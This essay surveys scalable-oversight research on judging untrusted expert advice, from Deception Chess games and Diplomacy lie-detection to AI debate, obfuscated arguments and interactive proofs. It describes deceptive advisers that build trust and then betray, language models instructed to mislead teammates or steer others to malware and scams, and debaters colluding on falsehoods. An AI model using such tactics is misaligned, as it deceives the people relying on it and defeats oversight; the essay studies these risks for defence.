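Alex's first serious mistake came on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn deep into Black's position. Zane had overlooked Black's best reply and did not object to the move. He then proposed a continuation that a chess program later judged worse than giving up the pawn.

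On move 21, Zane and Adam both wanted to place the queen in the centre of the board. Aphyer thought this was clearly the best move, so he argued against it. He warned that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed him and chose a quieter square. When the players later checked the game with a program, they found that the queen could have been trapped, so the warning Aphyer had made up saved Alex from what might have been a losing blunder.

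Black then made several bad moves in a row. On move 30, Zane recommended a pawn advance that would have led to a simpler, winning endgame, but it looked like a sacrifice and everyone distrusted it. Alex played something else and won anyway. At the end, he said he was 70% sure Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex had mostly tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move improved his position than to think of a good move himself, and he avoided risky positions even when his advisers strongly recommended them. He also took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good. This was reasonable because unanimous advice includes the honest adviser's real opinion, but that opinion can be wrong, as Zane's was on move 17.

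Zane regretted recommending the suspicious-looking pawn advance, although he still thought it was right. He wondered whether an adviser who wants the player to win should sometimes be less than completely honest about which move is best, but admitted that this would be risky. Morris described the same temptation in honest advisers who want to keep a listener's trust. One reader suggested that the adviser could openly say that X is the best move but looks suspicious, and that the player may prefer Y. This keeps the adviser honest, but a liar could use the same words to steer the player to a bad Y.

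Adam had the opposite problem. He kept recommending a pointless king move that everyone else thought was bad. He later explained that he could not withdraw it, since an honest adviser would not change his mind just because two probable liars and a weak player disagreed with him.

Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest, then betray Alex late in the game. He gained Alex's trust, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game ended before he could exploit it. He thought he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the computer had lasted another 15 moves. Alex's win is therefore poor evidence that Alex could resist a patient liar.

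In the second game, Conor Bekaert was honest, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine lied. Max was unsure of chess notation, the letters and numbers that identify moves. On move 15, his advisers told him to advance the pawn at the edge of the board, but he advanced the one beside it. A similar misunderstanding may have affected his second move.

Conor strongly advised Max to trade queens on move 17, but Max took Blake and Henri's advice and moved a knight. Five moves later, White was attacking his queen. Blake told him to take a rook, but Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time, so he took the rook at once. He lost his queen and was checkmated on move 34.

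Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He had thought there was only one liar, which may help explain why he listened to Blake and Henri on move 17. But it does not explain why he took the rook, since that was Blake's idea. When Zane told him there was a second liar, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Max lost despite judging his advisers well, whereas the player who won had misjudged his.

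### What the two games can prove

Zane thought that the trouble with notation and the shortage of time had muddied the result of the second game. One reader objected that both belonged to the test. People who need advice from a far more capable AI system will be confused and short of time too, and a good adviser should foresee their mistakes and prevent them. The honest adviser could have stopped to teach Max the notation. If he had been afraid to, because the pause might look like a trick, that would have been worth knowing. (Conor did explain some of it during the opening.)

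Another reader replied that a player who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if all his advisers were honest, and that nobody would give an important technical problem to a complete beginner. Zane added that people in the real situation would at least understand what they were trying to achieve.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. The loss is relevant to whether a beginner can use expert advice when some of the experts are lying. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm the lies did, because Max didn't play similar games with three honest advisers for comparison.

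Readers also argued about how the advisers should settle their disputes. One proposed that they play complete games against each other from the current position while the player watched, since a liar could win these only by finding good moves. Zane ruled this out because someone deciding whether to follow an AI system's plan for the world can't test the plan first, and he wanted the chess to have the same limitation. But it is hard to separate discussing moves from playing them out. If one adviser says that a move loses to a certain reply, and another answers with a way to meet that reply, they are already playing the game in words. A possible compromise was to let each adviser make one recommendation and answer one question about it.

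Two games prove very little. One win and one loss are compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere from about 1% to about 99%, and the players, advisers and opponents all differed between the two games. If Zane's estimates are right, Alex would have scored about 9% against Komodo on his own, so the advice probably helped him, but he may just have been lucky. One reader suggested choosing an opponent weaker than the player. A win would then mean less, but if the player lost to someone he normally beat, the lying advisers would be the obvious explanation. Zane never organised a third game.

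### Cross-examining both sides

A dishonest chess adviser may need to lie only two or three times in a game, so testing whole games takes many hours for each lie observed. Richard Willis, another member of the forum, preferred single positions that were hard to judge. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) presented two such positions, each with two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, who recommended different moves. Willis wrote the words of both advisers.

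In the first position, readers saw a finished debate and could not ask questions. Three of the five who said which way they leaned chose the worse move, including the two with the highest ratings. The strongest of them called one of the honest adviser's arguments total nonsense, though Willis really believed it. A weaker player began by agreeing with the honest adviser, but couldn't follow its analysis, became suspicious and switched sides. He later used a chess program and found that the adviser had missed the best continuation, the omission that had first made him doubt it. Another reader picked the right move partly for a reason unrelated to the debate: it looked like a move a computer would find and a human wouldn't.

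The first position turned out to be a poor test because both moves left Black with the better game. In the second, the honest adviser's move gave White an advantage worth about two pawns, while the deceptive adviser's move left White about two pawns worse off.

One player, who put his Chess.com rating at around 1450, questioned both advisers at length about this position. He asked them about lines he had already studied, to see whether their answers matched his own. He also bluffed, telling them that he trusted neither and would choose between two other moves, and asked each for a quick opinion. Then he chose the deceptive adviser's move and said he was about 75% confident. He thought he could have reached 85% with more time.

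The deceptive adviser misled the player by saying, truthfully, that if Black captured a pawn, White could then win material by force. The player concluded that the capture was bad for Black, when in fact it would leave Black winning. He said that he couldn't see why even six moves later with a program's help, and that he would never have found it in a real game. All the traps he had set for the advisers concerned a different reply by Black.

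Willis thought the player could have exposed the disagreement by asking the honest adviser about the capture. The player agreed that he would have needed at least two more questions. But Willis also doubted that the player would have known which side to believe. The honest adviser had already described almost the same sequence when answering the bluff, and had warned that Black would come out slightly better despite losing material. The player didn't realize that this was the information he needed.

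The experiment involved one player and one position, and Willis argued both sides himself. He guessed that the bluff was a bluff, so both of his advisers effectively knew it. Two real advisers who couldn't see each other's answers might have revealed more.

### Choosing between chess programs

A weak player can sometimes do better with a tool that does not require understanding the moves. In freestyle chess, players may consult as many programs as they like during a game. As of 2015, people far below master level could do better than the programs did alone by choosing between several programs' suggestions. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a 2015 essay by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, poses a series of puzzles about how this might be possible.

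In the first, Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and she doesn't know which. For simplicity, every game ends in a win or a loss. She can't judge a position herself, but she can make the program play both sides from any position to the end.

When the program recommends a move, Alice tries it out in this way. If her side wins the trial, she makes the move. If it loses, she tries every other legal move and switches if one of them wins. Suppose the recommended move throws away a won game. The program has then already made its only mistake, so it plays the trials perfectly. Her side loses after the bad move and wins after a good one, so she switches. Suppose instead that the recommended move is right, but her side loses the trial because the program blunders during it. The program will play the other trials correctly, so she will switch only if another move also wins.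 As long as different first moves don't lead back to the same positions, Alice will play perfectly, although neither she nor the program can do so alone.

The essay shows how the non-expert can still succeed with two programs, one perfect and the other capable of two mistakes, if both mistakes lie along the same line of play. It leaves open what happens if they lie on different lines.

The programs that Lipton and Regan call liars are only fallible. The first puzzle depends on the program playing to win for whichever side it is given. A hostile program that recognized what Alice was doing could recommend a losing move and then play badly for the other side in the trial, so that the move appeared to win. To prevent this, Alice would need to have the other side played by a second program that did not have the same aim.

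### Advice and false offers in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same moment. Players often need each other's help, and breaking a promise at the right time can win the game. Researchers have used it to study how people take advice and how they might detect deception.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, into an adviser. In 12 games with 41 players, it suggested moves, messages to other players, both or neither, chosen at random each turn. Novices who barely knew the rules accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, while veterans accepted 6.4%. Both groups used few of the suggested messages.

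The novices could match the veterans when they had advice. In the five games where novices received suggestions for both moves and messages, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four of a game's seven players usually are. The novices followed the advice less closely as a turn went on. About 80% of their planned orders matched it at the start of a turn, and about 70% did by the end.

CICERO's advice was meant to help, so the study doesn't show how novices would do with a lying adviser. But the people who gained most from the advice would also be the most exposed to a liar, because they followed it most often and had the least knowledge to help them reject a bad suggestion.

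CICERO can also help to spot deception by other players. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked for offers that were too good to be true. They used CICERO's estimates of how well each player would do after any combination of moves to calculate three quantities:

- *Bait* is what the person receiving the offer would gain by accepting it, if the other side kept its promise.
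- *Switch* is what he would lose, having accepted, if the other side broke its promise.
- *Edge* is what the other side would gain from his accepting, if it meant to break its promise all along.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that Austria offers Italy a joint attack. Italy expects a score of 7 if both do as agreed, 5 if it declines and Austria still does its part, and 3 if it accepts and Austria betrays it. The bait is 7 − 5, or 2, and the switch is 7 − 3, or 4. If Austria breaks the agreement, it would score 6 if Italy accepts and 4 if Italy declines, so its edge is 6 − 4, or 2. The offer is suspicious because all three values are positive.

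Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to combine these numbers with the wording of the message. They tested it on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, from games in which the players had marked their own lies. When the program flagged a message, it was right 95% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how many lies it missed. The language model Llama 3, asked to judge the messages directly, flagged nearly half of them. About 15% of those were lies, which is little better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random.

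The method involves working out what the speaker would gain by lying, without judging anyone's manner or character. A weak player could not work this out for himself and has to rely on an expert program, so the method protects him only if he can trust that program.

### Language models as players

A commenter on the first game of Deception Chess suggested replacing all the participants with language models so that far more games could be played. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) did something similar in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200. Each turn, they received four possible moves of different quality, discussed them and voted. In some conditions, one copy had instructions to argue for a weak move. In others, all four read a warning that one of them might be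 an imposter.

The team played 20 games in each condition. The table shows how far ahead it was at the end of a typical game, measured in pawns. A copy playing alone finished level.

| Team | No warning | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest players | +1.98 | +0.47 |
| One honest player replaced by a weak one | +0.91 | +0.64 |
| One liar, early strategies | −1.16 | +0.72 |
| One liar, refined strategies | −2.85 | +1.45 |

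Without a warning, a liar did far more damage than a weak but honest player. This supports the earlier point that a hostile expert is worse than an incompetent one. The drop from +1.98 to +0.91 with a weak player was small enough to be due to chance.

The warning helped a great deal when there was a liar and did harm when there wasn't. Warned players behaved as if an imposter were certainly present. They accused honest teammates, and a few concluded that they must be the imposter themselves. A team that doesn't know whether it has a liar therefore faces the same kind of bet as Coleman's trust rule. The warning costs about 1.5 pawns if everyone is honest and saves about 4.3 if one member is a skilled liar, so it pays only if the chance of such a liar is above roughly 26%. Against the cruder liar, the figure is about 45%. (These are rough, because they use the median game in each condition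 and not the average.)

Reassurance that nobody was lying could also mislead players. In some games, a separate program read the discussion and reported how likely each member was to be lying. When there was no liar and the program reported nothing suspicious, players who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report. Some had taken a report that their teammates were honest as proof that those teammates were right about the move.

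Le Mercier and colleagues got the best results against the skilled liar by letting the separate program silently expel anyone it suspected. It removed the liar in 89% of games, and the team finished 2.62 pawns ahead. Unlike in Deception Chess, however, the liar was no better at chess than the players it was trying to fool, and the team kept no memory of earlier turns, so nobody could build trust and then betray it.

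*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the arrangement of one adviser and one advisee. It tested six recent language models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, picking the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing the one software change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent advice at every step. It had instructions either to help or to mislead, and the model doing the task was not told which.

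The models succeeded in about 71% of tasks on their own, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with hostile advice. Models that did better alone were not reliably better at resisting the hostile adviser. There were only 24 tasks, four of which involved websites, so the results for any single model are uncertain.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate how much good or harm the suggested action would do. On average, every model rated the hostile suggestions negatively and the helpful ones positively, so the models had not made full use of what they could tell about the advice. Robinson and colleagues built a procedure that used these ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's value, and followed the advice only when that estimate compared well with the model's own ability. With this procedure, the models did about as well under hostile advice as they had done alone, and kept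 most of the benefit of helpful advice.

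## Setting rival advisers against each other

A chess player with one adviser has to find the flaw in a bad suggestion himself. If he has a second adviser who wants the opposite result, that adviser has a reason to find the flaw and point it out. Courts use this principle when they let each side attack the other's evidence in front of a jury that knows little about fingerprints or poisons.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such competition brings out facts that the parties can withhold but not falsify. In the example of used cars with inspection reports, suppose a buyer doesn't realise that a missing report is a bad sign. He pays £5,500, the average value, for any car without a report, so the seller of a grade 3 car hides his report and gets £2,500 too much. Then suppose a rival dealer has copies of all the reports and gains whenever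 the buyer pays less. The rival will reveal every grade from 1 to 5, and the sellers will reveal every grade from 6 to 10. The buyer will always learn the grade, even though he hasn't worked out anyone's motives.

Gentzkow and Kamenica say that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. A lender who earns more on a more expensive car would not help the buyer as the second party, because he would hide the same reports as the seller. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision maker, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A sophisticated buyer who knows what the seller wants may not need the rival.

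Opposed interests also matter when the advice is cheap talk. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan model a decision maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other. The decision maker never benefits from consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, one statement from each is not enough to reveal the whole truth.

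In the manufacturing firm, letting a rival adviser object can deter a small exaggeration but not a large one. The manager wants 0.05 more capacity than the head of the firm does. Suppose a finance director wants 0.05 less, and the head promises to build whatever the manager asks for, or 0.10 less if the director objects. The right amount is 0.40. If the manager says so, the director has no reason to object, because 0.30 is as far from the 0.35 he wants as 0.40 is. If she says 0.45, the director objects and gets exactly 0.35, which leaves her worse off than the truth would. But if she says 0.55, his objection brings the figure down to 0.45, which is what she wants. Krishna and Morgan show that a longer exchange, in which the experts can answer each other, may bring out the whole truth.

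The head of this firm knows which way each adviser leans, but the client studied by Thordal-Le Quement does not. Each expert either is unbiased or wants the client to take as large an action as possible, and each consultation costs the client something. A biased expert imitates an unbiased one to discourage the client from consulting anyone else. As a result, the client can be worse off when more experts are available, when they are more trustworthy, or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

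### Advisers who compete for the client

An adviser may not care what the client decides, as long as the client listens to him and not to his rival. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, studied a client who bets repeatedly on whether a lottery will come up black or white. Before each bet he chooses one of two advisers. Both see the same evidence about the odds, and he hears both forecasts and then the result.

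The client in their model gives each adviser a weight, w, and hires the one with more. After each round, he multiplies each weight by c², where c is the probability that the adviser gave to the colour that came up, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8, the ignored one has 0.2, and the chance of black is 40%. The favoured adviser stays close to the truth and says 4/9. If the ignored one also tells the truth, the weights will hardly move, and he will still be ignored. If he says that black is certain and black comes up, the new weights are in the ratio

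0.8 × (4/9)² to 0.2 × 1², or about 0.16 to 0.20,

and he takes over. If white comes up, he loses influence that was doing him no good. An adviser who cares only about being hired should therefore be honest when favoured and contradict his rival when ignored.

In seven experiments with 802 participants, the researchers programmed one adviser to be honest and the other to follow a milder version of this strategy. The second adviser lied only when the participant was ignoring it and the evidence was weak. Over 20 rounds, it consistently won more influence than the honest adviser, although its forecasts were no more accurate. This held for individuals, groups that voted anonymously and groups that discussed the choice.

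Feedback did not protect the honest adviser, even though these clients learned the result of every bet, because a lie about a nearly even bet looks just like an unlucky forecast. The lies did little direct harm, since the strategic adviser told the truth to anyone who hired it. But an adviser with a hidden motive could win a client in the same way and then betray him.

Many clients now get their second opinion from a chatbot, and an adviser can often predict that opinion by asking the same chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who has a target for the client's decision and shifts his advice to offset the AI's. Suppose he wants a homeowner to ask £300,000 for her house. Her own guess is also £300,000, the AI suggests £270,000, and she averages whatever figures she has. If he knows she will consult the AI, he says £330,000 and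 she settles on £300,000. If there is only an even chance that she will, his best figure is about £309,000. She then settles on about £305,000 without the AI and £293,000 with it, so he misses his target either way.

An adviser who can foresee a second opinion can therefore adjust his advice to offset it, but he can't fully do so when he doesn't know whether the client will seek one. The model assumes that she averages the advice without asking why it differs. It also covers an adviser who wants her to reach the truth, and his adjustment then corrects the AI's error. In a forecasting experiment with 69 people, a simple rule for offsetting the AI's error made the participants' final forecasts more accurate on average.

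### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes making AI systems compete for a human judge's verdict. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

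Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge therefore needs to hear only the one chain of objections that the debaters think matters most, rather than every possible argument about holidays.

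Chess shows how much work this can save. A game with 40 turns for each side and about 30 legal moves per turn has 30⁸⁰ possible lines of play, or roughly 10¹¹⁸. If one adviser claims that White is winning and the other denies it, they can play the position out. The judge watches a single line and needs only to recognise checkmate. Irving and colleagues make the same point about Go, where a novice can count the score at the end of a game whose moves he didn't understand. One game would settle the dispute if both advisers played perfectly, and it is still good evidence if they are merely strong players.

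*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems come in the form of a game between two players. Debaters can turn some other problems into one. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check the addition and test that number instead of testing a million.

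Irving and colleagues describe the judge's reach in the language of computational complexity. Let H be a quick procedure that the judge can carry out and q the question. On his own, he can answer only what H(q) settles. With one adviser, he can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as the combination of a safe. With two opposed advisers making one statement each, the first side wins if

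there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and real judges are not algorithms.

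In one small test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel each to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but both could choose which ones to show. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate in which the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start, the judge sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest program could change its digit to suit the pixels already shown, that figure fell to 74.4%.

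### What debate assumes

The most important assumption is that the honest side is as able as the liar. If a chess master lies about a position and a club player defends the truth, the master will probably win the game and mislead the judge. Debate between two copies of the same AI system removes most of this imbalance, but the copies may also share a hidden motive. If they care more about some outside result than winning the debate, they can both defend the same false answer, as experts paid by the same company would.

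A lying adviser can beat an equally able honest one if the truth takes far more work to defend than the lie. The theory in *AI safety via debate* assumes both sides have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better using only moderate computation, even if its opponent has vastly more.

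The judge also has to be willing to accept a well-supported conclusion they didn't already believe. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, that line may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who judge well, or training them. They add that a judge must learn to treat one exposed falsehood as decisive, even if the same debater also made a more moving point that nobody answered.

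Finally, the debate has to end at something the judge can check. In the digit game it ended at pixels that neither side could fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried the method with human debaters and judges. They fixed several faults in the rules but could not fix the problem they called *obfuscated arguments*, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

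Suppose Alice claims that a 200-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 100-digit primes. Bob knows from a quick test that she is wrong, but the judge doesn't understand the test, and it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that nothing between 2 and the number's square root divides it. Bob asks her to split that range, and she says that neither half contains a divisor. One of these two claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. To narrow the range down to a divisor, he would have to guess the correct half about 330 times in a row. After one wrong guess, he is disputing a true claim, and Alice wins.

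Bob won the earlier debate about counting primes because he knew the right figure for every part of the range, but here he knows only that the whole is wrong. The judge can't take his word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a lying Bob would say the same if the number were prime. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this difficulty arises naturally when a debate repeatedly splits a long calculation until one part is small enough for a human to judge.

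In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a partial answer called *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a part and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the divisor is either, she can't reliably beat sensible estimates, so hiding the error from everyone no longer helps her. The proof covers honest debaters only when the conclusions of their arguments survive small errors in the probabilities.

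### Debate against a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues to a less-informed judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the advisers, who cited sources and answered the judges' questions over three rounds. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

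Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views finished 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, small enough to be due to chance.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
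| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

A consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded about half of the judges who had initially been right to abandon their answer. In debates, one debater always defended the right answer. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than after a consultancy.

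Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and subjects that few people know well. Across five experiments, 507 people each made one judgment. The researchers had about half of them start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Judges in the debate group chose between two specific statements, read a debate of three short turns a side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

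The debate result is encouraging but modest. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but random guessing would have scored 50%. When the second question was about a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but not significantly. Groups that combined their judgments by a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. When no mistaken belief had been planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models began with far more knowledge of the subjects than the human judges had, so debate could help them less and hurt them more. When several copies of one model discussed a case, a minority that was right gave in to the majority more often than a minority that was wrong,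 even when the right minority had been more confident. In more varied panels, wrong minorities gave in more often.

### Missing evidence and missing skill

Some of these differences depend on what the judge lacks. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy because a debater could quote the passage that settled the matter. A judge who lacks only evidence can use it as soon as he sees it. The classifier in the digit game also lacked only evidence, since it was good at recognising digits but did not have the picture.

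The weak chess player can see the whole board but lacks skill. Debate has worked less well in cases like his. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic with no information hidden, and found that the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution. Neither model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points over hearing from the solver alone in three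 of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might offer an input that would make the program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without testing it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But the pattern suggests that an unskilled judge benefits from a critic who can turn a dispute into something the judge can check.

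In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had advisers cooperate instead of compete. Two advisers who disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate, which is about what it would get by guessing between two answers. Much of the advantage comes from cases in which the adviser who was wrong adopts the other's answer, so the judge has nothing left to decide.

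That is a good way to use honest advisers who make mistakes. But an adviser with a hidden motive won't give in, and if he persuades the honest adviser to give in, the judge will hear two experts agree on a falsehood. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers are generally honest, and say that their method and debate are similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

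A judge who simply believes a consultant is right half the time, because the experimenter made the consultant wrong in half the cases. Most real advisers do better than that. Taking all of the consultancy sessions in the COVID-19 study together, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when he didn't. On those figures, a single adviser does better than the 70.1% achieved by debate if he argues for the truth more than about 70% of the time. (This is only a rough guide, since judges who knew the odds might listen differently.)

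Critics of the comparison prefer *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and told them it was usually but not always correct. Some first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when it was wrong but gave no advantage overall. Another test of fairness is to give the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. If debate does no better than that, any benefit to the judge comes from hearing both sides rather than from the cross-examination.

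Open consultancy is a suitable comparison for an adviser who is honest but sometimes mistaken. For an adviser with a hidden motive, even assuming that he tells the truth half the time may be too generous, because the relevant figure is how often he tells the truth on questions where he could gain by lying.

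## Checking the advice or limiting its reach

Someone who can check an adviser's answer doesn't need to know how often the adviser lies. Checking usually takes some knowledge of the subject, but sometimes a person with none can do it well.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. To test this, the man puts the balls behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who can see a difference will always know. If there is no difference, the friend can only guess, so his chance of being right is 1/2 each time and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, for ten times in a row.

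Even if the man was sceptical at first and thought there was only a 1% chance that the balls differed, ten right answers would raise that chance to about 91%, because they multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 1,024. He would still have no idea what red looks like. He only has to keep the coin toss secret, since a friend who saw the swap in a mirror could pass the test with two identical balls.

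The test shows that the friend can tell the balls apart, but he might be going by a scratch on one of them rather than by colour. It also protects the man only from a false claim that the balls differ. A friend who wants him to believe that two different balls are identical can guess at random and look just like someone who sees no difference.

### Questions that expose a false claim

Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an *interactive proof*. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* questions him, using random choices that he can't predict. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Perfect debaters can settle the same class of problems for a judge,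 so in theory one untrusted adviser can be as useful as two opposed ones.

Random questions replace the second debater. When Alice gave a false count of the primes below a million, Bob caught her because he knew which half of her count was wrong. Without Bob, a judge who picked a half at random each time would almost certainly miss the error.

A better method is to mix the two halves. Suppose Alice says that there are nine primes below 20, when there are really eight: four below 10 and four above it. To make her total come out, she says that the halves contain four and five. The judge picks a random whole number x from 0 to 999 and asks her to justify the figure for

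(lower half) + x × (upper half).

With her numbers, this is 4 + 5x, but the true value is 4 + 4x. The two are equal only if x is 0, so 999 times out of 1,000 she has to defend another false figure. Dividing the error differently doesn't help her, because her expression and the true one can be equal for at most one value of x. The judge repeats the step on ever shorter lists until a single number is left, and her figure for it is almost certainly wrong.

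The verifier still has to find out that the last number is wrong, and that number combines everything in the original list. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed how to rewrite any problem in PSPACE so that the verifier can quickly calculate the last number himself.

In principle, a chess master with unlimited computing power could prove to a beginner that White can force a win within 80 moves, and the beginner would only have to do arithmetic. No real master or program could give this proof, because the calculations would have to cover every possible line of play.

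### When the person checking makes mistakes

Shamir's verifier never makes a slip. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a fallible person in its place, questioning a language model. Their analysis needs two figures for each check. The first, q, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is the least chance that he does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every mistake he makes lets a false claim through, so the chance that it passes is at most

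1 − c(1 − q).

In the game with the balls, q is 1/2. Suppose the colour-blind man sometimes forgets whether he swapped the balls, and that he rejects his friend's claim after one wrong answer. The table shows what the two figures guarantee over ten rounds if the friend plays perfectly.

| Chance that the man carries out a round correctly | A false claim survives at most | A true claim survives at least |
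|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 1,024 | 100% of the time |
| 99% | 1 time in 927 | 90% of the time |
| 90% | 1 time in 395 | 35% of the time |

The checker's mistakes help a liar only a little, but they can easily make him reject an honest friend, who has to pass all ten rounds. Extra rounds therefore make it harder for a false claim to pass but also give a true one more chances to fail. If the checker tires easily, there may be no number of rounds that keeps both errors acceptably low.

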